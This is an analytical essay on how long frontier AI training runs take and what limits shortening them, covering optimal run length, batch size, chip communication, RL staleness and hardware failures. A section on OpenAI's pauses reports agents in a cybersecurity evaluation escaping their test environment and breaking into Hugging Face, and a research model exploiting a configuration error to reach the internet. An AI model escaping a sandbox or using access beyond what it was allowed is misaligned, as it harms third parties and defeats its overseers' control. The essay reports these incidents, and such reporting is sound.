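News outlets have reported a length for only one recent run, that of GPT-6 Astra, and it is roughly half what the trend implies. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, after what the company called its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days but names no source for it. Infobae's cost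 estimate of $500 million to $1 billion is that duration multiplied by the number of chips and an hourly price, so it doesn't confirm the duration. Infobae also doesn't specify whether the 90 to 120 days include RL. If the figure is right, runs may have stopped lengthening near the early end of Emberson and Edelman's interval, though a single run can't establish that.

Exact timings exist for some smaller models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that took about 5.7 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. One main phase lasted about 23 days on up to 512 chips. Another stage, mid-training, used about 5% of the project's chip-hours but took seven days because the developers ran it on 64 chips. With perfect scaling, it would have taken about a day on all 512. A stage can therefore take a long time because the developer gives it few chips, so run lengths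 alone don't show how fast developers could have gone.

### Why runs grew longer while software improved

Emberson and Edelman estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which would cut the time needed to train an equally good model by two-thirds each year. Developers instead used the whole gain to make better models, and also trained them for longer. If training compute grew fivefold a year, then effective compute, which also counts the efficiency gains, grew about fifteenfold a year.

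Longer runs were attractive partly because chips are slow to obtain. In its article on building up compute, Epoch AI estimates that a developer needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, and one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands. It estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly another year. A developer can extend a run by a month on an existing cluster without building anything new.

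Spending also grew more slowly than training compute. According to the same article, OpenAI's compute spending rose around 2.2 times, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. Emberson and Edelman estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, so the larger budget would have bought about three times as much. To increase training compute fivefold, a developer would need another factor of 1.7. Runs that are 1.4 times longer provide most of that, and using a larger share of the chips could provide the rest. This rough calculation applies one company's spending to the whole frontier, but it shows why developers might lengthen runs even as their software improves.

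Magic, a small company, has described making the same choice with an efficiency gain. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that its recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times fewer operations, for roughly $0.5 million. Magic then scaled the run up tenfold, to about $4 million. On Magic's own private code, the error measure fell from 0.202, level with DeepSeek's, to 0.194. The company says it will keep scaling. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these results, but they illustrate a developer using higher efficiency to make a better model rather than stopping at an equally good one.

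Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra, according to Infobae. With perfect scaling, those chips could repeat Astra's reported run in about a month, or do four times as much training in the time that run took. Huang's forecast doesn't include a run length.

### The best length for a run

A developer commits to a recipe at the start of a training run, while one who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. The faster these improve, the greater the disadvantage of a longer run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out how a developer should balance training for longer against starting later.

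Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date T. The effective compute that a day of training provides grows at a rate g with the date on which the run starts. A run of length L has to start at T − L, so

total effective compute = e^(g(T−L)) × L

up to a constant. Since T is fixed, the developer should choose L to maximise L × e^(−gL). The derivative of this is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is zero when

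L = 1/g

An extra day of training is worth more than a day's wait for better tools until the run reaches a length of 1/g, after which waiting is worth more.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so the rates for hardware and algorithms can be added. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used 0.281 for hardware, a 1.32-fold gain each year, which on its own gives a best run length of 3.6 years. For algorithms they used 0.541, based on a 44-fold gain over seven years. The rates add up to 0.822, which gives a best run length of 1.22 years, just under 15 months.

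Emberson and Edelman repeated the calculation with newer estimates. Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year has a logarithmic rate of 1.10, and hardware progress of 1.35 times a year has a rate of 0.30. These add up to 1.40, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Nearly all the revision from 15 months to 9 comes from the higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The old estimate relied on image-recognition systems, and Sevilla and colleagues had already warned that it was probably too low for language models. The new estimate is still uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 6 times a year, which is the main reason the best length could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

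Rising budgets complicate this. If a developer can't add chips once a run has started, it pays to wait for a bigger budget as well, and with the 2022 rates the best length falls to 6.5 months. Emberson and Edelman left budgets out because they think developers can add new chips during a run. But in May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a version in which the developer can do so while the recipe stays fixed. With h, s and i for the logarithmic rates of hardware, software and investment, the best length is the solution of

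(1 + s/(i+h)) × hL + (s × i/(i+h)²) × (e^((i+h)L) − 1) = 1

With the 2022 rates, this gives 10.2 months instead of 15. Budgets still matter because a better recipe raises the output of every chip, including those that arrive later, so a developer whose cluster is growing gains more by waiting for the recipe. With Emberson and Edelman's rates and spending growth of 2.2 times a year, the same equation gives about seven months, so their ceiling of 8.6 months may be a little high.

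If AI makes software progress much faster, the best run length shrinks further. At ten times today's logarithmic rate, one year would bring ten years of today's progress, making algorithms about 59,000 times as efficient (3^10). The combined rate would be about 11.3 and the best length just over a month. The table uses the simple formula and also compares a three-month run with the best one.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain in a year | Best run length | Effective compute from a three-month run, as a share of the best |
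|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimate | 1.7 times | 14.6 months | 45% |
| 2025 estimate | 3 times | 8.6 months | 67% |
| Twice the 2025 rate | 9 times | 4.8 months | 91% |
| Three times the 2025 rate | 27 times | 3.3 months | 99% |
| Ten times the 2025 rate | 59,000 times | 1.1 months | 46% |

At the 2025 rate of algorithmic progress, a three-month run is much shorter than the best length but still achieves two-thirds of the largest possible effective compute. A developer might accept that loss in return for an earlier release or less risk. Three months becomes the best length when algorithmic progress is about 3.4 times as fast. Until then, a developer who follows this calculation has no reason to train for less than three months, so the lack of shorter runs so far isn't strong evidence that they are impossible.

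The calculation also weakens one argument for the bottleneck-shift view, that competition discourages short runs because a rival who trains for longer with the same recipe gets a better model. A developer who starts later can use a better recipe. At ten times the 2025 rate, the recipe would become about six times as efficient in two months. A one-month run with the new recipe would then achieve more than twice the effective compute of a three-month run ending on the same day, with a third of the operations.

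Developers would want this but may not be able to achieve it. The shortest feasible run could be longer than a month for engineering reasons. The calculation also takes the tenfold rate as given. If researchers need the results of large runs to find better algorithms, slow runs would prevent progress from becoming that fast.

The fixed deadline is another simplification, since developers can often wait for a better result. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so the company whose run is closest to the best length will have the strongest model in any given quarter. They treat their results as upper limits, because uncertainty about future progress makes long commitments less attractive. The formula doesn't apply to a developer who rents a small part of a cloud provider's chips. That developer would do better to wait as long as possible and then train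 very briefly on many more chips.

### A new leader every seven weeks

New models appear much more often than the length of a frontier training run would suggest. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

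Some of those changes involved very small gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 with a score of 144.6, and o3 replaced it 16 days later with 147.1. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, so their order isn't certain. A change of leader also doesn't mean any one company has become faster. If four companies each released a new leader every 28 weeks, with the releases evenly spaced, the lead would change every seven weeks.

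But individual companies release models quickly too. These are OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with dates and scores from Epoch AI:

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 155.9 |
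| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.6 |

The average gap between releases is 52 days. If every model had needed its own run of 90 to 120 days, OpenAI would have had about two runs going at any time. A company with several clusters can do this, though each run gets fewer chips than if the company used all its chips on one run. Overlapping the runs makes releases more frequent, but doesn't get a new idea into a finished model any sooner.

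Some of these models probably also shared a pretraining run. Epoch's table doesn't record which of them share a base model, the network that pretraining produces before any post-training. Version numbers don't show this either, because a company can give a new number to an old base with more post-training. There are hints for a few open models, such as Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, which came out less than three months apart. Epoch gives both the same estimate of training compute, 4.4 × 10^24 operations, while the score rose from 141.0 to 143.8. This is consistent with a shared base, but two separate runs of the same size would look identical in the table, and the intervals around the scores overlap.

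Release dates are thus poor evidence of generation time. A new release shortens that time only if the developer's own researchers use it to build its successor. Frequent post-training updates could still help by giving researchers slightly better tools every few weeks during a long run.

### Improvement without new pretraining

The idea that developers can greatly improve an existing model is older than most of these releases. Davidson and three colleagues published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* in December 2023, and Chan and colleagues still cite it as a possible way around long runs. A much larger example followed in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared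 with 6 for models without this training. The difference may overstate how much RL adds, because developers have had good reason to put their best base models and most of their effort into reasoning models.

A bigger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, released a month later, is less than a seventh of that, yet GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index and Grok 4 scored 147.1. Epoch calls both compute estimates speculative.

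OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives better evidence on how much pretraining contributed. It reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which is their loss after pretraining, measured on a fixed set of text that they didn't train on. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8.

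Little of the later drop happened before 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The progress was considerable. On Epoch's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129, and GPT-5.2 scored 154 just over a year later.

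This supports Forethought's claim that developers can make AI much better without waiting for better pretraining. It doesn't show that OpenAI stopped pretraining new models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI may have pretrained several base models that had the same loss as earlier ones but were smaller, cheaper to run or quicker to train.

The measurements themselves have weaknesses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, the units that a model predicts. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change and so could hide some progress. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out data.

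Pretraining then began to improve much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a fit of two straight lines to the OpenAI data, in which log-perplexity falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The slow line averages a sharp early improvement and a long stretch with hardly any, since the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three years of decline at 0.022 a year.

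The recent acceleration weakens the argument that developers can go long without new pretraining. If post-training alone had been enough to stay competitive, OpenAI would have had less reason to improve its base models this quickly. But the acceleration also shows that pretraining can improve rapidly even though frontier runs apparently still take months. Better recipes and larger runs may both have contributed, but loss figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from each.

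By the summer of 2026, faster pretraining progress hadn't visibly sped up the rise in Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 161.0, almost exactly what you'd expect if the index had kept rising 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. However, OpenAI's pretraining trend had changed only four months earlier, and Fable 5 comes from a different company.

A developer who keeps the same base model may still need a large, long run to improve it, because RL runs can also reach frontier scale. OpenAI had to delay such a run in August 2026.

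### OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold at that date. The company continued smaller-scale training and evaluations to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

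OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the hold didn't block that release because the larger RL runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI doesn't give a start date for the hold, so we know only that it lasted at least ten days. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August but in September wrote of having "restarted" it.

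The episode shows that one delayed frontier run doesn't stop a developer's other work. OpenAI could finish and release a model while the run meant to improve later versions was waiting. This is expected of a company that overlaps its runs, and it is consistent with a production run delaying a future model without stopping research.

It is much weaker evidence on whether the next generation depended on that run. The hold may have delayed future versions of Astra by as long as it lasted, and a release in early September couldn't show such a delay. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, but doesn't say how much of this came from holding the run. It had also paused many smaller workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. Measuring dependence on the large run would require a case in which a developer delayed only that run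 and continued the rest of its research as before.

By 1 September, OpenAI had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company may have considered the large run more urgent. The large run could equally have been the first to meet the new security requirements, since one big project is easier to secure than many small ones.

The new safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce outputs. RL needs a lot of inference because the model has to attempt every task before it can learn from the result. On a fixed number of chips, monitoring on this scale could make RL runs noticeably longer, even if AI speeds up the research before them.

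A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed RL training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This time it had also stopped using its frontier models internally, so any slowdown in research during those 11 days could have come from losing AI assistance as much as from pausing training.

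## Engineering limits on shortening a large run

If algorithmic progress became ten times faster, frontier runs of about a month would give the best models, and Davidson's rule would require runs of about nine days. Epoch AI's nine-month ceiling on run length is economic, but engineering determines the shortest possible run, through how many steps must happen in sequence and how quickly a cluster can do each one.

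### Two equations for run time

The first equation is the one from the start:

run time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

Taken alone, it suggests that a developer with enough chips could make a run as short as they liked. A second equation shows why they can't:

run time = number of updates × time per update

The training program updates the model after processing each batch of text. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so the cluster can't do two at the same time.

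Both equations hold for every run. While each chip has plenty of arithmetic to do in every update, doubling the number of chips halves the time per update, and the developer can use the first equation to predict how long the run will take. As the developer adds more chips, each has less arithmetic to do per update and spends more of its time waiting for data from the others. Eventually the time per update stops falling, and the first equation still holds only because utilisation drops as fast as the number of chips rises. From then on, the developer can shorten the run only by making fewer updates.

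Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million. That takes about 1.9 million updates, and at five seconds each the run lasts about 108 days. The 100,000 hypothetical chips from the earlier example can perform 2 × 10^20 operations in five seconds at 40% utilisation. The table varies the batch size and the time per update.

| Tokens per update | Number of updates | Seconds per update | Run time | Chips needed at the same utilisation |
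|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.9 million | 5 | 108 days | 100,000 |
| 16 million | 1.9 million | 2.5 | 54 days | 200,000 |
| 32 million | 940,000 | 5 | 54 days | 200,000 |
| 16 million | 1.9 million | 0.5 | 11 days | 1 million |
| 100 million | 300,000 | 5 | 17 days | 625,000 |
| 100 million | 300,000 | 1 | 3.5 days | 3.1 million |

Bigger batches and faster updates both need more chips, because the run contains the same amount of arithmetic however the developer divides it. Batch size is also limited because the model learns less per token from very large batches, and update speed is limited because the chips need time to communicate.

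### Critical batch size

Each update to a model is calculated from a batch, which is a sample of the training data, and is an estimate of the best adjustment. A small batch gives a noisy estimate. Doubling the size of a small batch removes some of the noise, so each update can safely be larger and training needs about half as many of them. Once the estimate is nearly exact, a larger batch does little to reduce the number of updates. The batch size at which this reduction starts to shrink is called the critical batch size.

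McCandlish and colleagues proposed a simple formula for this in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use in their analysis:

improvement per update = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the suggested adjustment varies between examples. A batch as large as the noise scale gives half the largest possible improvement, and a batch four times that size gives 80%.

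Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, measured the effect directly. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters with many batch sizes and counted the updates each needed to reach the same loss. They define the critical batch size as the point where a run needs 20% more updates than it would if doubling the batch always halved them. Their results fit a curve of the form

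updates = a + b ÷ batch size

where a is the number of updates that would remain even with an unlimited batch. Combining the curve with the 20% definition gives approximate costs for going past the critical size:

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.17 | Unlimited |

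A developer with spare chips can therefore train faster by using a batch larger than the critical size, but this requires more computation in total. Compared with training at the critical size, a batch four times as large cuts the number of updates by a factor of 2.7 and raises total computation by half. No batch size can cut the updates more than about sixfold.

The critical size matters most, then, and it depends mainly on how much data the model trains on. Zhang and colleagues found that the critical size hardly changed when they made the model bigger but kept the data fixed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula, 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 30 trillion tokens this comes to about 50 million, three times the batch in the example. But this estimate extrapolates to about 200 times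 more data than the largest run for which the paper used the formula.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a run. The researchers took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training. They continued each copy for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. They then retrained the smaller model with a batch that started small and doubled twice. This run needed 43% fewer updates than the original and reached a slightly better loss.

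Better optimisers seem to raise the limit on batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compares batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens, and finds that the best achievable loss differs by no more than 0.004. The formula above gives a critical batch size of only 1.2 million tokens for that much data.

Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest batches, of up to 100 million tokens. It compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with Muon and a related method called SOAP. AdamW scales the adjustment to each of the model's numbers separately, while the other two take account of how the numbers in a layer are related. At these batch sizes, Muon and SOAP kept training stable and preserved the model's quality, whereas AdamW's results got worse. Nvidia's models also had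 expert layers, which tolerate large batches well because each expert processes only part of the batch. If a layer sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, an expert processes about 3% of the tokens on average.

The larger batches reduced accuracy somewhat. Khona and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. With Muon and a batch of 25 million tokens, it scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. With a batch three times as large, it scored 55.6%, which still beat AdamW's 54.5% at the smaller size. They confirmed Muon's advantage only up to about 5 × 10^22 operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If it holds for frontier models, a developer could train on 30 trillion tokens in 300,000 updates.

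### Communication between chips and the latency limit

Engineers have four main ways to divide a training run among chips. They can give each group of chips a copy of the model and part of the batch, split individual layers across chips, put different layers on different chips, or spread a layer's experts across chips. All four require the chips to exchange data. Groups with separate copies, for example, have to combine their results before every update, and chips that share a layer have to combine theirs each time data passes through it. Putting different layers on different chips requires less communication, but the later chips sit idle until the earlier ones finish. Engineers reduce this idle time by sending the batch through in small pieces.

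These exchanges become harder to hide as a developer adds chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph picture each chip's share of a matrix multiplication as a cube whose volume represents the amount of arithmetic and whose surface area represents the data the chip must move. With eight times as many chips, each cube has half the side length. Its volume falls to an eighth but its surface area falls only to a quarter, so each chip moves twice as much data per operation.

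Once the speed of the network is the limit, adding chips still makes a run faster, but less than proportionally. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would make the run four to five times faster.

Latency, the minimum delay before any calculation or message finishes, sets a harder limit. The data has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer needs two matrix multiplications in each direction, so

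shortest time per update = 4 × number of layers × latency

They assume a latency of 9 microseconds, based partly on their measurement that an Nvidia A100 chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix multiplication. A model with 100 layers then needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per update. At that speed, the 1.9 million updates in the example would take just under two hours, about 1,400 times less than the 108 days they take at five seconds each. Adding chips can't reduce the time below this minimum, but a developer would run out of chips long before reaching it.

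Chips begin to lose efficiency well before that point. For three-month runs on H100 chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation starts to drop noticeably above 2 × 10^28 operations, and that runs above about 2 × 10^31 are impossible at any utilisation. The lower figure is 40 times Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Frontier runs would reach that lower figure around the end of 2027 if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

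The same formula gives the shortest efficient time for a smaller run. The largest run that keeps chips busy grows with the square of the time available, so the shortest time grows with the square root of the run's size. For the hypothetical run of 3.5 × 10^26 operations, the shortest time is about 12 days, and the developer would need over 800,000 chips instead of 100,000. The 12-day figure is rough because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimates of size could be off by a factor of 10 or even 100, which would change the time by a factor of 3 to 10.

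Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assumed batches of only 4 million tokens. In their formula the shortest time is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured would cut it from 12 days to about three. Merrill and colleagues also found that the noise scale, which underlies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main assumption about how batches grow, underestimates the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. Faster links between chips help too. In a version of the H100 system with much faster connections, latency replaces bandwidth as the main constraint at around 3 × 10^30 operations.

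For pretraining at today's scale, developers are short of chips rather than near the limits of parallel training. This only partly supports the compounding-loop view, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to reduce the arithmetic or use the chips more efficiently to shorten a run.

### Waiting for attempts in RL

RL has an additional delay because the model has to produce its own training data. Usually, a fixed copy of the model has to finish a whole batch of attempts before the program updates the model. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale RL for language models still works this way.

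The developer can't update the model until the slowest attempt in the batch finishes. The model writes tokens one at a time, and an AI agent may also have to wait for a program to run or a website to respond. More chips let the developer run more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes about as long. If the attempts in a batch average two hours and the slowest takes eight, the chips assigned to them are idle three-quarters of the time.

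Long tasks make this a serious constraint. If each attempt takes eight hours, 500 strictly sequential updates take 4,000 hours, or about 167 days. They would take about three weeks with one-hour attempts and less than four days with ten-minute attempts. As developers train models on longer tasks, RL runs could therefore get longer even on much bigger clusters.

Asynchronous training avoids much of the wait. Some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model using whichever attempts have finished. But the model may have been updated many times by the time a long attempt ends, so the attempt shows what an older version did. Engineers call this lag staleness and measure it in updates.

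The training program can correct for staleness by weighting each attempt according to how much more or less likely the current model is to act the same way than the older model that produced it. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that very stale attempts can get extremely large weights, so a few of them dominate the update and make it noisy.

*GAC* (2026) measures how much training on stale data reduces performance. In tests on seven reasoning benchmarks, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.8% after ordinary synchronous training. When the training data was 16 updates old, the model scored four to five percentage points lower with existing correction methods. At 32 updates, GRPO, a standard RL method, broke down completely without a correction. With the paper's own method, which limits how closely successive updates align, the model scored 53.7% at 16 updates and training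 stayed stable at 32.

In the example, if training tolerates attempts that are 16 updates old, the developer can update the model 16 times during each eight-hour attempt, or once every half hour. The 500 updates then take about ten days instead of 167. If training tolerates attempts that are 32 updates old, they take about five days. But to keep the same batch size, the developer needs up to 16 or 32 times as many attempts in progress at once. Chips that would otherwise wait for slow attempts can run some of these, and the rest require more chips. Results from a fairly small model on reasoning benchmarks may also not carry over to frontier models that work on a task for hours.

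Staleness is also hardest to control on long tasks. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that occur during an attempt from those that occur while the finished attempt waits for the trainer. Better scheduling can reduce the second kind, but the first grows with the length of the attempt, and harder problems tend to need longer attempts. A system that discards the stalest data may therefore discard the hardest problems, which may be the ones the developer most wants the model to learn from.

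RL on long tasks thus supports the bottleneck-shift view better than pretraining does. AI could help by designing better corrections or finding shorter tasks that teach the same skills. Faster tools would also help if waiting for them takes up much of each attempt.

### What AI-written code has saved

AI can also speed up a run by improving the code that runs on the chips. The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent in which Google's Gemini models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in one of Gemini's training kernels, which are small programs that run directly on the chips. The change sped up that kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

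A 1% saving shortens a 100-day run by one day. The gap between the kernel's 23% speedup and the 1% saving is an example of Amdahl's law. Making a kernel 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%, so if that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel took up only around 5% of the total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

The same project sped up research far more than it sped up the run. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. The bottleneck-shift view predicts this pattern, but a single kernel in 2025 is a small test of what AI can do.

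Some later gains are much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Klarna's engineers had probably left more room for improvement than Gemini's. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it describes a circuit that AlphaEvolve designed for Google's next generation of AI chips. Better chips could speed up runs more than better kernels can, but developers have to wait for factories to make them.

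Faster code can shorten a frontier run only so far. If the run uses 50% of its chips' peak speed, perfect code could at most double its speed, and getting there would take about 69 successive 1% savings in running time. This limit doesn't apply to code that reduces the amount of arithmetic, or to a less precise number format, which raises the peak speed. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Khona and colleagues found that their large-batch results also held in an 8-bit format.

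### Failures and instabilities

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave chip failures out of their model. They think failures in clusters of at least a million chips are difficult but probably manageable. A hypothetical example shows that failures matter more as runs get shorter.

Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average, and a failure stops the whole run. A 100-day run on 100,000 chips would then have about 5,500 failures, one every 26 minutes. After each failure, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If the program saves a copy every five minutes and restarting takes three minutes, the run loses about five and a half minutes per failure, or about 21 days in total.

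If the developer instead uses a million chips for ten days, the same number of failures occur, because the total chip time is the same. They still delay the run by 21 days, about twice as long as the training itself. To benefit from the larger cluster, the developer has to recover from failures faster, or keep the healthy chips working while a spare replaces the broken one. This is ordinary engineering work that AI might do well, but the developer can fully test it only on a very large cluster.

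A run can also go wrong without any broken hardware. The loss sometimes jumps, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and change the settings. Some of these problems appear only in large models. Khona and colleagues found one in SOAP, an optimizer that keeps statistics about recent adjustments. Its usual version refreshes part of its calculation only every ten updates or so, and with a large batch, the outdated information made the loss swing up and down. A model with 621 million parameters recovered and went on to train normally, but the same flaw ruined the run of a model with 8 billion parameters. Refreshing the calculation at every update, with the latest data included, fixed the problem.

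A developer who had tested only the smaller model could have mistaken a fatal flaw for a minor one. At frontier scale, such a mistake can waste weeks, and running small experiments faster wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

Large runs can nevertheless go smoothly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated loss spike in the entire pretraining of an open model with 11 billion active parameters (those used for each token). The developers increased the batch size in stages and monitored the run closely enough to see problems in small parts of a batch. Instability may therefore result more from trying new methods than from size itself, which would make it worse for a developer whose AI researchers often change the training recipe.

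### When a better algorithm needs fewer updates

Supporters of the compounding-loop view can reply that most of these limits apply only to a given training recipe. A more efficient algorithm may need fewer updates as well as less arithmetic, which would also shorten the sequential part of the run.

Whether a more efficient training method reduces the number of updates in a run depends on where the efficiency comes from. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the number of updates needed to reach a given loss depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. A method that lets a model learn equally well from half the data therefore roughly halves the number of updates. If a method instead achieves the same loss with a model half the size and the same data, it reduces the compute per update but leaves the number of updates almost unchanged.

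Suppose algorithms become 100 times as efficient, and the developer uses the whole gain to shorten the run, training a model a tenth the size on a tenth of the data. If the batch size stays the same, the run needs a tenth as many updates. But if the critical batch size shrinks along with the data, as Zhang and colleagues' formula implies, and the developer always trains at the critical batch size, the number of updates falls only about 3.4-fold. The cluster then has to complete each update about 30 times faster to make the run 100 times shorter.

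That seems possible for pretraining. The efficiency gain would shorten the 100-day run on 100,000 chips to one day. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula puts the shortest efficient time for a run of that size at about 1.2 days, or less with batches larger than 4 million tokens. So developers could probably use algorithmic gains to shorten pretraining on the same chips by a factor of 10, and perhaps 100, before communication became a serious obstacle.

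Updates can be very quick on a small scale. The record run in the NanoGPT speedrun makes roughly 1,400 updates, each taking less than 60 milliseconds, but its eight chips exchange data far more easily than 100,000 would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses the speedrun's 700-fold speed-up over GPT-2 as a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency, though part of that speed-up came from doing the arithmetic faster rather than doing less of it.

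In RL, an algorithm that learns more from each attempt needs fewer updates. If it learned as much from 50 updates as today's methods do from 500, the strictly sequential run with eight-hour attempts would take 17 days instead of 167. But a method that only reduces the arithmetic within each update would barely shorten that run, because nearly all of its time is spent waiting for attempts to finish.

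## Scale experiments and what small runs reveal

A frontier run, however long, delays research only if researchers need its result before they can continue. If they can predict the result from small experiments, they can start on the next recipe while the run is still going. But small experiments can mislead them in two ways. A change to the recipe may help a large model much more, or much less, than a small one, and a small run may measure something other than what the researchers want to know.

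### Taking a modern model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) try to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If many separate inventions produced that gain, removing them one at a time from a modern model should show how much each contributed.

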